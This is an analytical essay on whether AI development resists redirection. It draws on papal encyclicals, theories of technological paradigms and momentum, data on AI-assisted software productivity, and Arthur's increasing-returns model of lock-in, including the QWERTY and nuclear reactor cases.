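# Whether AI development reinforces itself and resists being turned to other ends

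## The claim and what would show it true or false

In 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si’*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) on care for the natural environment. He wrote in paragraph 108 that the technological paradigm had become so dominant that people could hardly manage without its tools, and that it was harder still to use them "without being dominated by their internal logic". The paradigm he described is a way of thinking in which people treat the world as raw material to control and let technical means set the standard for judging everything. He listed nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and knowledge of DNA among the sources of modern power, but did not include AI.

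Applied to AI, the claim has two parts. The first is about people who use AI. For example, a hospital might buy a system to support its doctors and, some years later, be arranging the doctors' day around what the system handles well. It could not easily go back, because every other hospital would have done the same. The second part is about people who build AI. The claim here would be that companies keep making more capable models because of their investors, their rivals and their own earlier successes, and that they would continue in much the same direction even if their directors came to want something else. Francis wrote mainly about users, so the part about builders extends his claim and could be false even if he was right about users.

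He also did not call the paradigm inescapable. In paragraph 112 Francis wrote that people have the freedom to limit technology and direct it towards another kind of progress, and two paragraphs later he called for slowing down. In paragraph 107 he attributed the way technology shapes social life to the interests of certain powerful groups, which is a different explanation from the "ironclad logic" of paragraph 108. If powerful groups direct technology, other groups could redirect it, but if its direction follows from its own logic, it hardly matters who is in charge. Much of the argument about AI depends on which explanation is closer to the truth.

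### How companies build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Training starts from a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. Engineers feed it text, code and images, and an algorithm adjusts the values after each batch so that the network predicts the data a little better. In later rounds they reward the model for giving answers that people prefer and for completing tasks. Training requires computing power, or "compute", from specialised chips in large data centres. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) attributes the rise of this method to suitable algorithms, large data sets and graphics chips, which together made training practicable at a new scale. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate that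 the compute used in training grew about fourfold a year over fourteen years, which compounds to a more than 250-million-fold increase.

Few companies can pay for training on this scale. Those that do are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and several Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Their models are general-purpose. The same model can write software, draft a contract and answer a question about a rash, so a customer can put it to a new use without anyone training another. It may therefore be fairly easy to change what people do with AI, but harder to change what developers aim for in training, which is more general capability.

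### Halting, slowing and redirecting

People who say that AI "resists redirection" may mean that nobody can halt it, that nobody can slow it, or that nobody can turn it to other ends. Halting means ending the development of more capable models. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Redirection, in the strict sense, means changing what the technology is developed for. Any one of these could be impossible while the others remained possible.

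If so many countries have the chips and the know-how that somebody will always train the next model, nobody can halt AI. But a tax on chips could still slow it down, and public money could shift research from office work to, say, new antibiotics.

Pacing could fail where a halt would succeed, even though a halt looks like the extreme case of slowing down, because rivals might be able to agree on a stop but not on a speed. An inspector can find out whether a data centre is drawing power, but would find it much harder to tell whether the engineers inside have found a way to get twice as much out of the same chips. If so, a ban would hold but developers would evade a limit on pace, and the buyers of AI might still have plenty of say over what it was used for.

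Or governments might be able to slow or stop AI development but not redirect it. In that case, they could cap the compute used for training, or shut training down altogether, but at any pace they allowed, companies would still build the same kind of general model for the same customers.

Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. A company that holds a model back for two months has shown that it can pace itself for that long, but the model it then releases may do exactly what it would have done anyway. This matters when comparing the disputes of 2026, which are mostly about speed, with the papal text, which is mostly about ends. When Francis wrote that employing technology "as a mere instrument" had become inconceivable, he was complaining that people no longer choose their goals independently of it, and a slower AI industry would not change that.

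### Two meanings of "technological paradigm"

Francis used the phrase "technocratic paradigm" for a way of thinking that spreads through a whole culture. In paragraph 109 of Laudato Si', he wrote that it also tends to dominate economic and political life, where people accept every technical advance with a view to profit. The papal documents use the phrase for letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. The philosophical argument behind it comes largely from the theologian Romano Guardini.

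The economist Giovanni Dosi had already given the phrase a narrower meaning. Economists at the time tended to explain technical progress either by demand, as if the market picked from a menu of available technologies, or by science, as if economic activity had nothing to do with it. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) argued that progress comes from the interaction of the two. He modelled his account on the historian Thomas Kuhn's work on science, and argued that engineers have something like the paradigm Kuhn described among researchers in a field, a shared view of which puzzles are worth solving and what a solution looks like.

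Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, explain that a paradigm, in Dosi's sense, contains a picture of what users need, a selection of scientific principles to draw on, rules of thumb about where to look for improvements, and criteria for what counts as better. Chip engineers, for example, agreed that they should make circuits smaller. Once many firms share a paradigm, their separate efforts add up to a trajectory, a long run of improvements in a fairly constant direction. Chips improved exponentially in density, speed and cost per bit, while aircraft steadily improved in the trade-offs between power, take-off weight, cruising speed and range.

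A change of paradigm changes what engineers try to improve. When electronics used glass valves, engineers worried about heat loss and vacuum quality. With solid-state components, heat mattered less and miniaturisation mattered far more. Dosi and Nelson reserve the term "radical innovation" for shifts of this kind and call all other progress "normal", however large or fast it is. By that definition, a fourfold yearly rise in training compute can be normal progress, so speed alone doesn't show that a technology has changed direction or that it could.

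Dosi and Nelson point out that if paradigms did not hold technologies on course and engineers could freely recombine techniques, users with different needs, in countries with different prices, would end up with increasingly varied designs. Yet almost every time researchers have plotted a product's main characteristics over time, they have found that designs stay within a narrow band. Dosi and Nelson admit that researchers have studied production processes much less. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) makes the stronger claim that these patterns hold even where relative prices differ.

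Steady demand could also produce a smooth curve, though. Airlines everywhere wanted roughly the same thing, which would keep progress steady and in one direction. Aircraft followed two trajectories, one civilian and one military, and it is hard to explain the split without mentioning who was buying. Dosi and Nelson grant much of this, writing that the available technical opportunities limit the range of directions but usually leave significant room within it.

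Choice is also possible at the start. Dosi described economic and institutional forces as selecting which paradigm becomes established, and he offered no mathematical model to predict the winner. Later, choice is more limited but still possible. Cimoli and Dosi expected that lasting shocks to prices or demand could irreversibly change which paradigm spreads, if an alternative exists.

Whether AI has a paradigm in Dosi's sense, and whether it could change, depends on how broadly one defines the paradigm. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, defines it as particular neural network designs, such as the transformer (the design behind most current language models), trained on large data sets and special hardware. It argues that such a paradigm then influences industry standards, teaching and research priorities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*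 defines it much more broadly. Its examples of a real alternative are copying human minds into computers and building systems that make minimal use of learning. Replacing the transformer with another trained network would change the paradigm under the narrow definition but not under the broad one.

Either paradigm could also change without the other. If engineers dropped the transformer but head teachers went on judging schools by whatever a machine can score, Dosi's paradigm would have changed but Francis's would not. The reverse would happen if a country kept the transformer but stopped treating efficiency as the measure of a good school.

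### Structure, choice and two tests

In a structural explanation of AI's course, the outcome would be much the same if different people held the same positions. In a choice-driven explanation, the outcome depends on decisions that identifiable people could have made differently. Both can be true of different outcomes. Perhaps somebody was always going to build large language models, but particular executives decided how much testing to do before releasing them.

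One way to tell them apart is to ask whether AI development would stay on the same course if somebody replaced the people in charge. This is a thought experiment, but real events sometimes come close to it, such as when a company changes its chief executive. The replacements should be people who could plausibly get the job and keep it. If investors only keep executives who ship products, a new executive will soon behave like the old one, and the investors' selection is then part of the structure. The number of people replaced at once also matters. Replacing one chief executive changes little, because rivals carry on as before, but replacing all of them, along with the heads of government who could regulate them, might change a great deal. If the course would survive the first change but not the second, these people could alter it together, though none of them could do so alone.

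The other test is whether a feasible effort would change the course of AI development, and whether the change would last. "Feasible" needs a limit, because a world government that destroyed every chip would certainly redirect AI. A sensible limit is the kind of effort that governments or groups of companies have managed before. A change that reverses when the effort ends doesn't count, because it only diverted development temporarily.

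Economists have studied this question for energy. *Power Couple?* (2026), on AI and investment in renewables, cites a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which good climate policy moves innovation towards clean technology, and the shift lasts after governments relax the policy. It also cites empirical work in which higher energy prices and taxes moved inventors towards cleaner technologies. To explain why dependence on carbon has nevertheless been so durable, the paper offers a model in which private decisions to expand and public decisions about clean capacity can, under certain conditions, lock each other in. So a policy push can work in principle, but governments may not make one, or it may be too weak.

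The two tests can give different answers. A fuel tax changes what car makers build, whoever runs them. Their behaviour is structural because the people are interchangeable, yet a parliament can change it with a single vote. The reverse also happens, when a few determined people choose to keep doing something and nobody outside can make them stop.

### Three positions

Strong technological determinism holds that technology follows its own course and society adapts. Replacing the people involved makes no difference, and attempts to change the course fail or fade. The AI start-up Mechanize has defended something close to this view for the automation of work. The view is most plausible when the outcome is described loosely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives two examples from the railways of a single political event setting the course of an industry. British companies fought over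 the gauge, the distance between the rails, until Parliament set a standard in the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, more than twenty incompatible gauges gave way to the same standard, in large part because the Union won the Civil War. A determinist could reply that some common gauge was coming anyway and politics only decided which. Both readings can be right, so anyone who calls AI's course inevitable needs to say how specific an outcome they mean. It would count heavily against strong determinism if people had kept a feasible and profitable technology undeveloped for decades simply by refusing it.

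A more moderate position, which the historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum, is that technologies are easy to steer when young and get harder to steer as they gather capital, skills and organisations. On this view, the result of the push test depends on when it is applied. The Gauge Act fits, since Parliament passed it early in the railway age, though it changed the width of the track and not what railways were for. It is hard to say how old AI is in the relevant sense, because the research goes back to the middle of the twentieth century but most of the money and the data centres arrived very recently.

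The third position is open choice, the view that the course depends at every stage on what people with power decide, and that talk of necessity mostly serves them as an excuse. Francis leans this way in paragraph 112, where he cites cooperatives of small producers that adopt less polluting methods. The example is modest, because a cooperative changes only its own production. Evidence against open choice would be a case in which people clearly wanted a different course, had the authority to order it, tried, and failed.

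### What might hold the course in place

Six processes could make AI development hard to redirect. People may adjust their ends to suit the means available, which the political theorist Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation, and so come to want whatever AI does well. Increasing returns may make the current methods more attractive each time someone adopts them. Rivalry may keep companies and states going even when all would rather slow down. As investment and dependence grow, stopping may mean losing more than any single actor will accept. Profit may pull researchers towards the uses that pay best. AI systems already help engineers build the next ones, which may leave less time for anyone to step in.

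## How a technology comes to set the ends it serves

Reverse adaptation begins when a tool makes some results easier to achieve and count than others. Suppose a telephone helpline for lonely people buys software that directs calls and writes up the notes. The managers can now see how many calls each volunteer answers in an hour, and the software raises that number. The next year they print it in their annual report, and the council that funds them starts comparing helplines by it. Spending two hours with one caller now looks like a poor use of a volunteer's time. Nobody has decided that long conversations are worthless, but volunteers who have them get awkward questions, and new volunteers learn to keep calls short. When the managers next have money to spend, they buy more software of the same kind, because they now judge purchases by calls per hour and the first software raised that number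 more than anything else they had bought.

None of this has to happen. The council could ask how callers felt a month later, or the managers could protect long calls even though these make the figures look worse. They could also conclude, after thinking about it, that short calls with more people do more good, which would be a respectable reason to change the helpline's ends. On this argument, there is a loss only if people drop an end because the tool cannot serve it and would still, if asked, say that it mattered, which is hard to check.

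### Heidegger, Ellul, Guardini and Winner

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger started with how people see things before they choose any measure. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he argued that modern technology is above all a way of seeing the world as stock, ready for use. His example was a power station on the Rhine, whose operators see the river as a supplier of water pressure. An old wooden bridge, by contrast, leaves the river as it was. He thought people were starting to see one another as stock too. If he was right, the helpline's managers already thought of callers as a quantity to process, and different software would change little. Heidegger did not think people could simply decide to see things differently, but he hoped reflection and art might make it possible.

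In the same year the French sociologist Jacques Ellul published *La Technique*, which appeared in English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean every method that people have worked out rationally for efficiency, including filing systems and advertising as well as machines. He described technique as self-augmenting. Engineers and administrators make thousands of small improvements, each improvement makes others possible, and nobody needs to intend the overall result. Technique also creates problems, such as traffic jams, which people then try to solve with more technique. Ellul thought that once one method is measurably more efficient than another, people hardly choose between them, because anyone who prefers the slower method seems irrational. This would explain why the managers find it hard to defend long calls at a budget meeting.

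In *The End of the Modern World* (1950), the theologian Romano Guardini argued that people had gained power over nature much faster than they had learned to answer for how they used it. Francis quotes his complaint that power takes its norms from "alleged necessity", from usefulness or from security. The word "alleged" separates Guardini from Ellul, because it implies that people often plead necessity to avoid taking responsibility for a choice.

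In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner moved the argument from ways of seeing to organisations. He described how those that run large technical systems try to control their markets and influence their regulators, look for missions that suit their equipment, and encourage the needs they then serve. For example, a space agency that owns a very large rocket has a reason to propose a journey that needs it. This version is much easier to check than Heidegger's. A historian can look up what an electricity company spent on persuading households to buy electric heaters, but it is not clear what record would show that people had begun to see a river as stock.

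### What Francis and Leo XIV added

In paragraph 106 of Laudato Si', Francis wrote that people used to receive what nature allowed but now try to extract everything possible from it. This is close to Heidegger's point about the Rhine. In the next paragraph he wrote that people take the method and aims of science as a model for the whole of life, so decisions that look purely practical also settle what kind of society they will live in. In paragraph 110 he blamed specialisation for making it hard to see the larger picture. At the helpline, the software engineer looks after the routing and the accountant looks after the budget, and perhaps nobody is responsible for noticing that the long conversations have stopped.

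Francis was less clear about what drives the process. In paragraph 108 he quoted Guardini's view that technology advances "neither for profit nor for the well-being of the human race" but for power. In the next paragraph, however, he gave profit as the motive. The difference matters because a tax can make a project unprofitable, but it would do much less to stop people who wanted power and were willing to pay for it.

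In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* repeated Pope Francis's warning about the technocratic paradigm and applied it to AI. Paragraph 94 adds that people may come to judge one another mainly by the results they produce. According to paragraph 104, this could happen because every technical tool contains choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise. A moral assessment therefore has to look at how people designed a system as well as how they use it.

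AI makes it harder to say whose values a technology contains, as Leo XIV partly recognised. In paragraph 98 he wrote that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, because they set up the conditions for training and do not design every detail. A developer who chooses what to reward in training may therefore end up with a system that still isn't neutral, but has priorities nobody chose.

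His larger addition concerns ownership. States used to guide most innovation, he wrote in paragraph 5, but private companies, often working across borders, now lead it. In paragraph 95 he listed what they control, including data and computing power, and noted that this lets them set the terms of everyone else's access. On this account, one should ask who sold the helpline its software and whether the seller earns more when calls get shorter, as well as what the software measures. In paragraph 106 he called for legal frameworks, independent oversight and sometimes slower adoption of AI. Without them, he warned, the people who control data and computing power would shape the rules, and everyone else would hear that the change was "necessary and inevitable".

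He was also unwilling to leave the matter to "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values. In paragraph 107 he objected that if a few people choose the values, a more moral AI only spreads their morality. He wanted political involvement strong enough to slow things down, so that communities could still take part and ask questions.

In paragraph 110, Leo called to "disarm" AI. He described a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, with commercial as well as military motives. To disarm AI, in his sense, is to free it from this competition and from monopoly control, and to stop assuming that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. He said explicitly that this does not mean rejecting technology, so disarming AI is closer to redirecting its development than to halting it. He did not say there who should disarm first or how rivals could check that the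 others had done so.

### A company that set out to double its output

Software companies are a good place to look for reverse adaptation because they adopted AI early and keep detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for review before it goes into the product.

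*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

That figure includes everything else that changed at the company. To separate out the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using the tools, relative to coworkers whose use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is a rise of 1.46 times. They are more confident of the direction than of the size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

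He and colleagues found several pieces of evidence against developers having gamed the public target. The easiest way to game it would have been to split the same work into more pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the email went out, and rose when each developer started using the tools. The researchers note that none of this measures what the extra code achieved.

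Other things changed that the target did not measure. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, by then the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Part of the spending increase may have come from developers switching from Cursor, another AI tool that the company phased out.

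Some employers go further and require employees to use AI tools. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which calls effective use of AI a fundamental expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who would not adopt it. Expectations can also rise without a formal requirement. *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (Axios, 2026) reports on an eight-month study of a technology company with about 200 workers. The researchers found that AI raised output but did not reduce the amount of work, and employers might come to expect the higher output as normal.

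### From more code to finished software

One company's records cannot show whether anyone outside it benefited. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all the kinds of tool studied, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install.

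Demand for the finished software rose even less. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But together, each month's new apps received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues also found no rise in downloads of new apps from Google's app store or of new extensions for its Chrome browser.

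The contrast also appears in *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions (small units of a program) that American developers produced, but raised their contributions of code by only 3.6%. A company that reported only the share of code written by AI would therefore make AI's effect on output seem much larger than it was.

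Someone who believes in reverse adaptation could say that the industry has started to produce what AI produces well, which is code, and has lost sight of what code is for. But there is a more ordinary explanation. Demirer and colleagues modelled software as a series of stages in which people combine the output of one stage with their own effort at the next. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

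[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is roughly the percentage by which the next stage grows for each extra 1% of input, and σ measures how easily more input can replace human effort. For autocomplete, early tools that suggest code as a developer types, the best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25, so ρ is −3. Autocomplete raised the number of changed lines by 228%, so A is 3.28, and the formula predicts about 54% more changed files, compared with a measured 51%. When the formula is applied to each of the four later stages in turn, the predicted gain shrinks to about 9% more releases. The measured gain was 10%.

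With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%, because people still have to check the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. Newer AI tools, which can carry out whole programming tasks alongside the developer, raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with the later stages. Demirer and colleagues say the model is very simplified, but it shows that the amount of code can grow much faster than the amount of finished software without anyone changing their mind about what software is for.

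The flat downloads also have benign explanations. People have limited time for apps and limited ways of finding them, and new products take time to gain users. Ratings and downloads are poor measures of how much an app is worth to its users, and the figures exclude software that companies write for their own staff.

### Whether the count displaced the purpose

At the company with the doubling target, AI made pull requests easier to produce, managers made them the measure of success, and spending on the tools grew. But software companies were counting commits and pull requests long before AI could write them, so the tools did not create the measure. The company's leaders might have chosen the same target if some other tool had sped up the work.

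Human review is a better candidate for an end that came to matter less. Reviewers catch mistakes and also learn how their colleagues' code works, but an AI reviewer can replace them only in catching mistakes. If fewer people understand the product, that will not show up in the number of pull requests or in the rate at which developers undo earlier changes, which He and colleagues found had stayed about the same.

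This too could be innocent. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle and may have run out of time. The company may also have decided that its engineers could ask an AI to explain unfamiliar code. Reviewers had not stopped caring, since pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. The case for reverse adaptation would be stronger if the managers learned that understanding had suffered, agreed that it mattered, and still kept the target unchanged.

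Work on older code could suffer next. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If managers keep comparing teams by pull requests, the people maintaining the product's old core will look slow, and ambitious engineers will want to work elsewhere. He and colleagues do not report that this has happened.

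Companies are adapting how they work. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice that companies make teams smaller and put more effort into the last stages, such as releasing and maintaining products. A company that followed this advice would reorganise its staff around the tool while still trying to ship good software. Winner's term applies only if the company also changes what it is trying to achieve.

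### Objections to the argument

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg accuses Heidegger and Ellul of essentialism, or treating technology as if it had one fixed nature whatever people build. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) he argued that they overlook both the differences among designs and the struggles that produce them. He had earlier written about Minitel, a network of small terminals that the French telephone service gave to households in the 1980s, mainly for looking up information. Users soon turned it into a way to message one another. Feenberg still thinks technology is not neutral, because designs carry the interests of whoever had a say in them. He wants more people to have a say.

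This objection seems right against Heidegger, whose account gives little reason to prefer one power station to another. It is weaker against Winner. The helpline example assumes only that a tool improves one number and that a council pays according to that number, not that technology has a fixed nature.

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the early bicycle in a 1984 paper. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it dangerous. Which bicycle was better depended on the rider. Makers tried many designs before most of them settled on the low "safety" bicycle, and the technology alone did not determine that modern shape.

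But one detail of the case supports the other side. Inventors offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it. They changed their minds when riders with air tyres started winning races. Race results, which were easy to measure, persuaded them when the promise of comfort had not, although this time the riders who wanted comfort got it as well.

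A small workshop could make a bicycle for riders whom the large firms ignored, but people who dislike the frontier AI models cannot train their own. Leo's point about private control of computing power is therefore a partial answer to Pinch and Bijker's objection, though the blame then falls on the technology's owners rather than on any logic inside the technology.

Another objection is that nothing could count against the argument. A believer can treat a company's decision to cut human review as confirmation, and can say that a company that keeps human review does so only for efficiency. Francis leaves himself open to this objection in paragraph 111, where he writes that even the best ecological initiatives can get caught up in the same logic, which lets a believer count apparent exceptions as further examples.

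A researcher could test Winner's version by asking people in an organisation, before they get the tool, what they are trying to achieve, then returning a few years later to see which aims have lost time and money and whether people still say those aims matter. The argument would be wrong about that organisation if the neglected aims did no worse than the others, or if people had dropped them for reasons they could defend. Winner suggested disconnecting a technology for a while to find out how far people had come to depend on it. The study by He and colleagues has excellent records of what developers did, but not of what they wanted, so its data cannot settle the question.

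### Whether people could choose otherwise

Both popes insist that people can choose a different course. This seems to contradict Francis's statement, four paragraphs earlier, that using technology as a mere instrument is "inconceivable". The two statements can both be true if "inconceivable" refers to what people imagine and the later statement refers to what they are able to do. For example, engineers at a company that has always counted pull requests may never think of working without a target, even though nothing prevents them.

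But Francis also wrote in paragraph 108 that people's capacity to make decisions is diminishing, and he relies on that capacity in paragraph 112. His position is consistent only if the loss is partial. He seems to have meant this, since he says that people do sometimes free themselves from the paradigm, but in that case "ironclad" was too strong a word for its logic.

Leo XIV avoids most of the difficulty. He calls the technocratic paradigm a tendency, and he treats inevitability as a claim people will make if politics gives way. He writes of "structures of sin" in paragraph 79, but maintains in paragraph 90 that believers "must and can choose" which projects to work on. He cites the abolition of slavery and the founding of the Red Cross as evidence that people can change history against resistance. Both are good examples of people overcoming powerful interests and old habits, but neither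 required them to turn a technology to other ends.

It remains unclear how much his readers can change through their own choices. If a few companies control the computing power, the course of AI is not fixed, because the people who run those companies could decide differently. But most of his readers do not run one. A teacher who refuses to let a machine mark her pupils' essays has made the kind of choice he asks for, but the companies will train the same model next year unless a great many other people, or a government, join her.

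## How increasing returns fix a technical path

People can also get stuck with a technology without their aims changing. A teacher may prefer an unusual word processor, but if all her colleagues use another one, their files open badly in hers and nobody in the staff room can help when it crashes. She may switch to theirs while still thinking hers is better. Once she does, the next person has even less reason to hold out. Economists call this increasing returns. It can end in lock-in, where leaving the common choice is more trouble than any single person will accept, even if another choice would be better.

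### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published its best-known version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each chooses A or B and keeps it. Half are type R, who prefer A, and the rest are type S, who prefer B. Nobody knows in what order they will arrive.

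What a person gets from a technology is a fixed amount, which depends on their preference, plus a gain for each earlier adopter, because makers learn from experience and sell later buyers a better version. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R (a_R is larger than b_R) | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S (b_S is larger than a_S) | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

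With increasing returns, r and s are positive. A person of type S will choose A, despite preferring B, when a_S + s·n_A is larger than b_S + s·n_B. Rearranging gives

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

Once A's lead exceeds the strength of the preference for B divided by the gain per adopter, both types choose A, so the lead can only grow. Likewise, if B gets far enough ahead, type R also chooses B, and B's lead can only grow.

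Suppose people get a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. The preference is worth 2, so everyone chooses the leading technology once it is more than 20 adopters ahead. For example, if A has 60 adopters and B has 35, someone who prefers B gets 13.5 from B but 14 from A.

Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. Arthur showed that one technology is certain to lock in eventually, but that nobody could predict which, even knowing everybody's preferences. With these numbers, lock-in takes 441 adopters on average. A technology that gets 10 ahead early on has about a 74% chance of winning, even though the lead may only reflect who replaced their equipment first.

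The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose A is initially worth 10 to everyone and B is worth 8, but each adoption of A raises its value by 0.1 and each adoption of B raises its value by 0.2. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second. Each later person also sensibly chooses A because it is the better option when they arrive. Nobody ever tries B, although it would have been better for everyone after about the first twenty if people had adopted it from the start.

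### What it costs to turn back

If A leads by 50 in the example with two types of adopter, its lead is worth 5 to each new adopter. Someone who prefers B would therefore get 3 more from A than from B, and a government that wants B to win has to pay them more than 3 to choose it. Someone who prefers A would get 7 more from A, so the government has to pay them more than 7. At a lead of 100, those minimums rise to 8 and 12. A subsidy of 2 would change nobody's choice at either lead.

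Winning one adopter hardly dents the lead, though. The government has to keep paying until B is more than 20 ahead and no longer needs help. If it pays each person just enough to choose B, the average bill grows like this:

| A's lead when the government starts | Adopters in a row who must choose B | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | about 11 |
| 20 | 41 | 41 |
| 50 | 71 | about 148 |
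| 100 | 121 | 525 |

Waiting until the lead doubles from 50 to 100 makes the job about three and a half times as expensive, because there are more people to win over and each costs more. These figures illustrate Hughes's idea of technological momentum.

Arthur concluded that a government that clearly prefers one technology should steer adoption toward it at the outset. But that is also when the government knows least about which technology will turn out better, and he warned that exploring many unknown technologies is expensive. Anyone who supports early action on AI has to accept that some of the money will go to approaches that fail.

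Arthur's results depend on the gains from adoption continuing. If they stopped after the first 15 adopters of each technology, a lead could never be worth more than 1.5, nobody would give up a preference worth 2, and both technologies would survive. Some technologies get worse with adoption. Hydroelectric dams, for example, tend to get more expensive as more are built, because builders use the best sites first. Arthur also assumed that people choose only once and that nobody owns either technology, so no company can cut its prices to catch up. Whether these assumptions hold for AI matters more than the exact numbers.

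### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced to a mechanical fault. Christopher Sholes found that the metal bars of his typewriter jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were selling machines that could not jam. Some of these had a keyboard with ten common letters in the home row, enough to write over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the jam-free machines started to offer QWERTY too.

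David argues that touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, was a method for Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices kept buying it because most typists knew it. Changing the keys on a machine was also getting cheaper, while retraining a typist remained expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the habits typists already had. Those habits came from an earlier machine with a mechanical fault that no longer mattered.

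David went further and said the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a rival layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on it became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. The blog Interesting Thing of the Day summarises the dispute that followed. Critics of the Navy study point out that Dvorak himself apparently helped to oversee it, and that typists get faster after retraining on any layout. Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about the man who ran a later government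 test in 1956. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, efficiently solved the problems their users had at the time.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three things people mean when they say history has trapped a market. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when one of two equally good video formats happens to win. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people could have known that another choice was better and had a workable way to get it, but did not. They argue that only the third kind is a market failure, and that good examples of it are very hard to find.

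Liebowitz and Margolis find avoidable lock-in rare partly because of how they define it. If it would cost too much to get millions of users to switch together, they conclude that the switch isn't worth making and that there was no error. But they are right that a standard's long life doesn't prove it was a mistake, and David's claim that the wrong system won rests on weak evidence. His account of how offices and typists settled on one layout doesn't depend on that claim.

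The quality of the QWERTY keyboard matters less to the question of redirection than either side thought. A country that wanted a layout for one-handed typing would have to retrain its typists even if QWERTY were ideal for everyone else. Similarly, current AI methods could be the best available for what companies want, and someone who wants something different could still find them expensive to replace.

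Nuclear power may be a better example of lock-in than the keyboard. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that reactors cooled with ordinary water dominate the market, although they are considered inferior, largely because the US Navy had developed them for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for civilian power stations, the Navy's design was too far ahead for them to catch up. If Cowan is right, the "small event" that fixed the path was a deliberate decision that one large buyer made for its own purposes.

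### Chips, software and transformers

In AI, the adopters are mostly research groups choosing a method. A method that others have already adopted offers them faster chips, free software, trained colleagues and published results to build on. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

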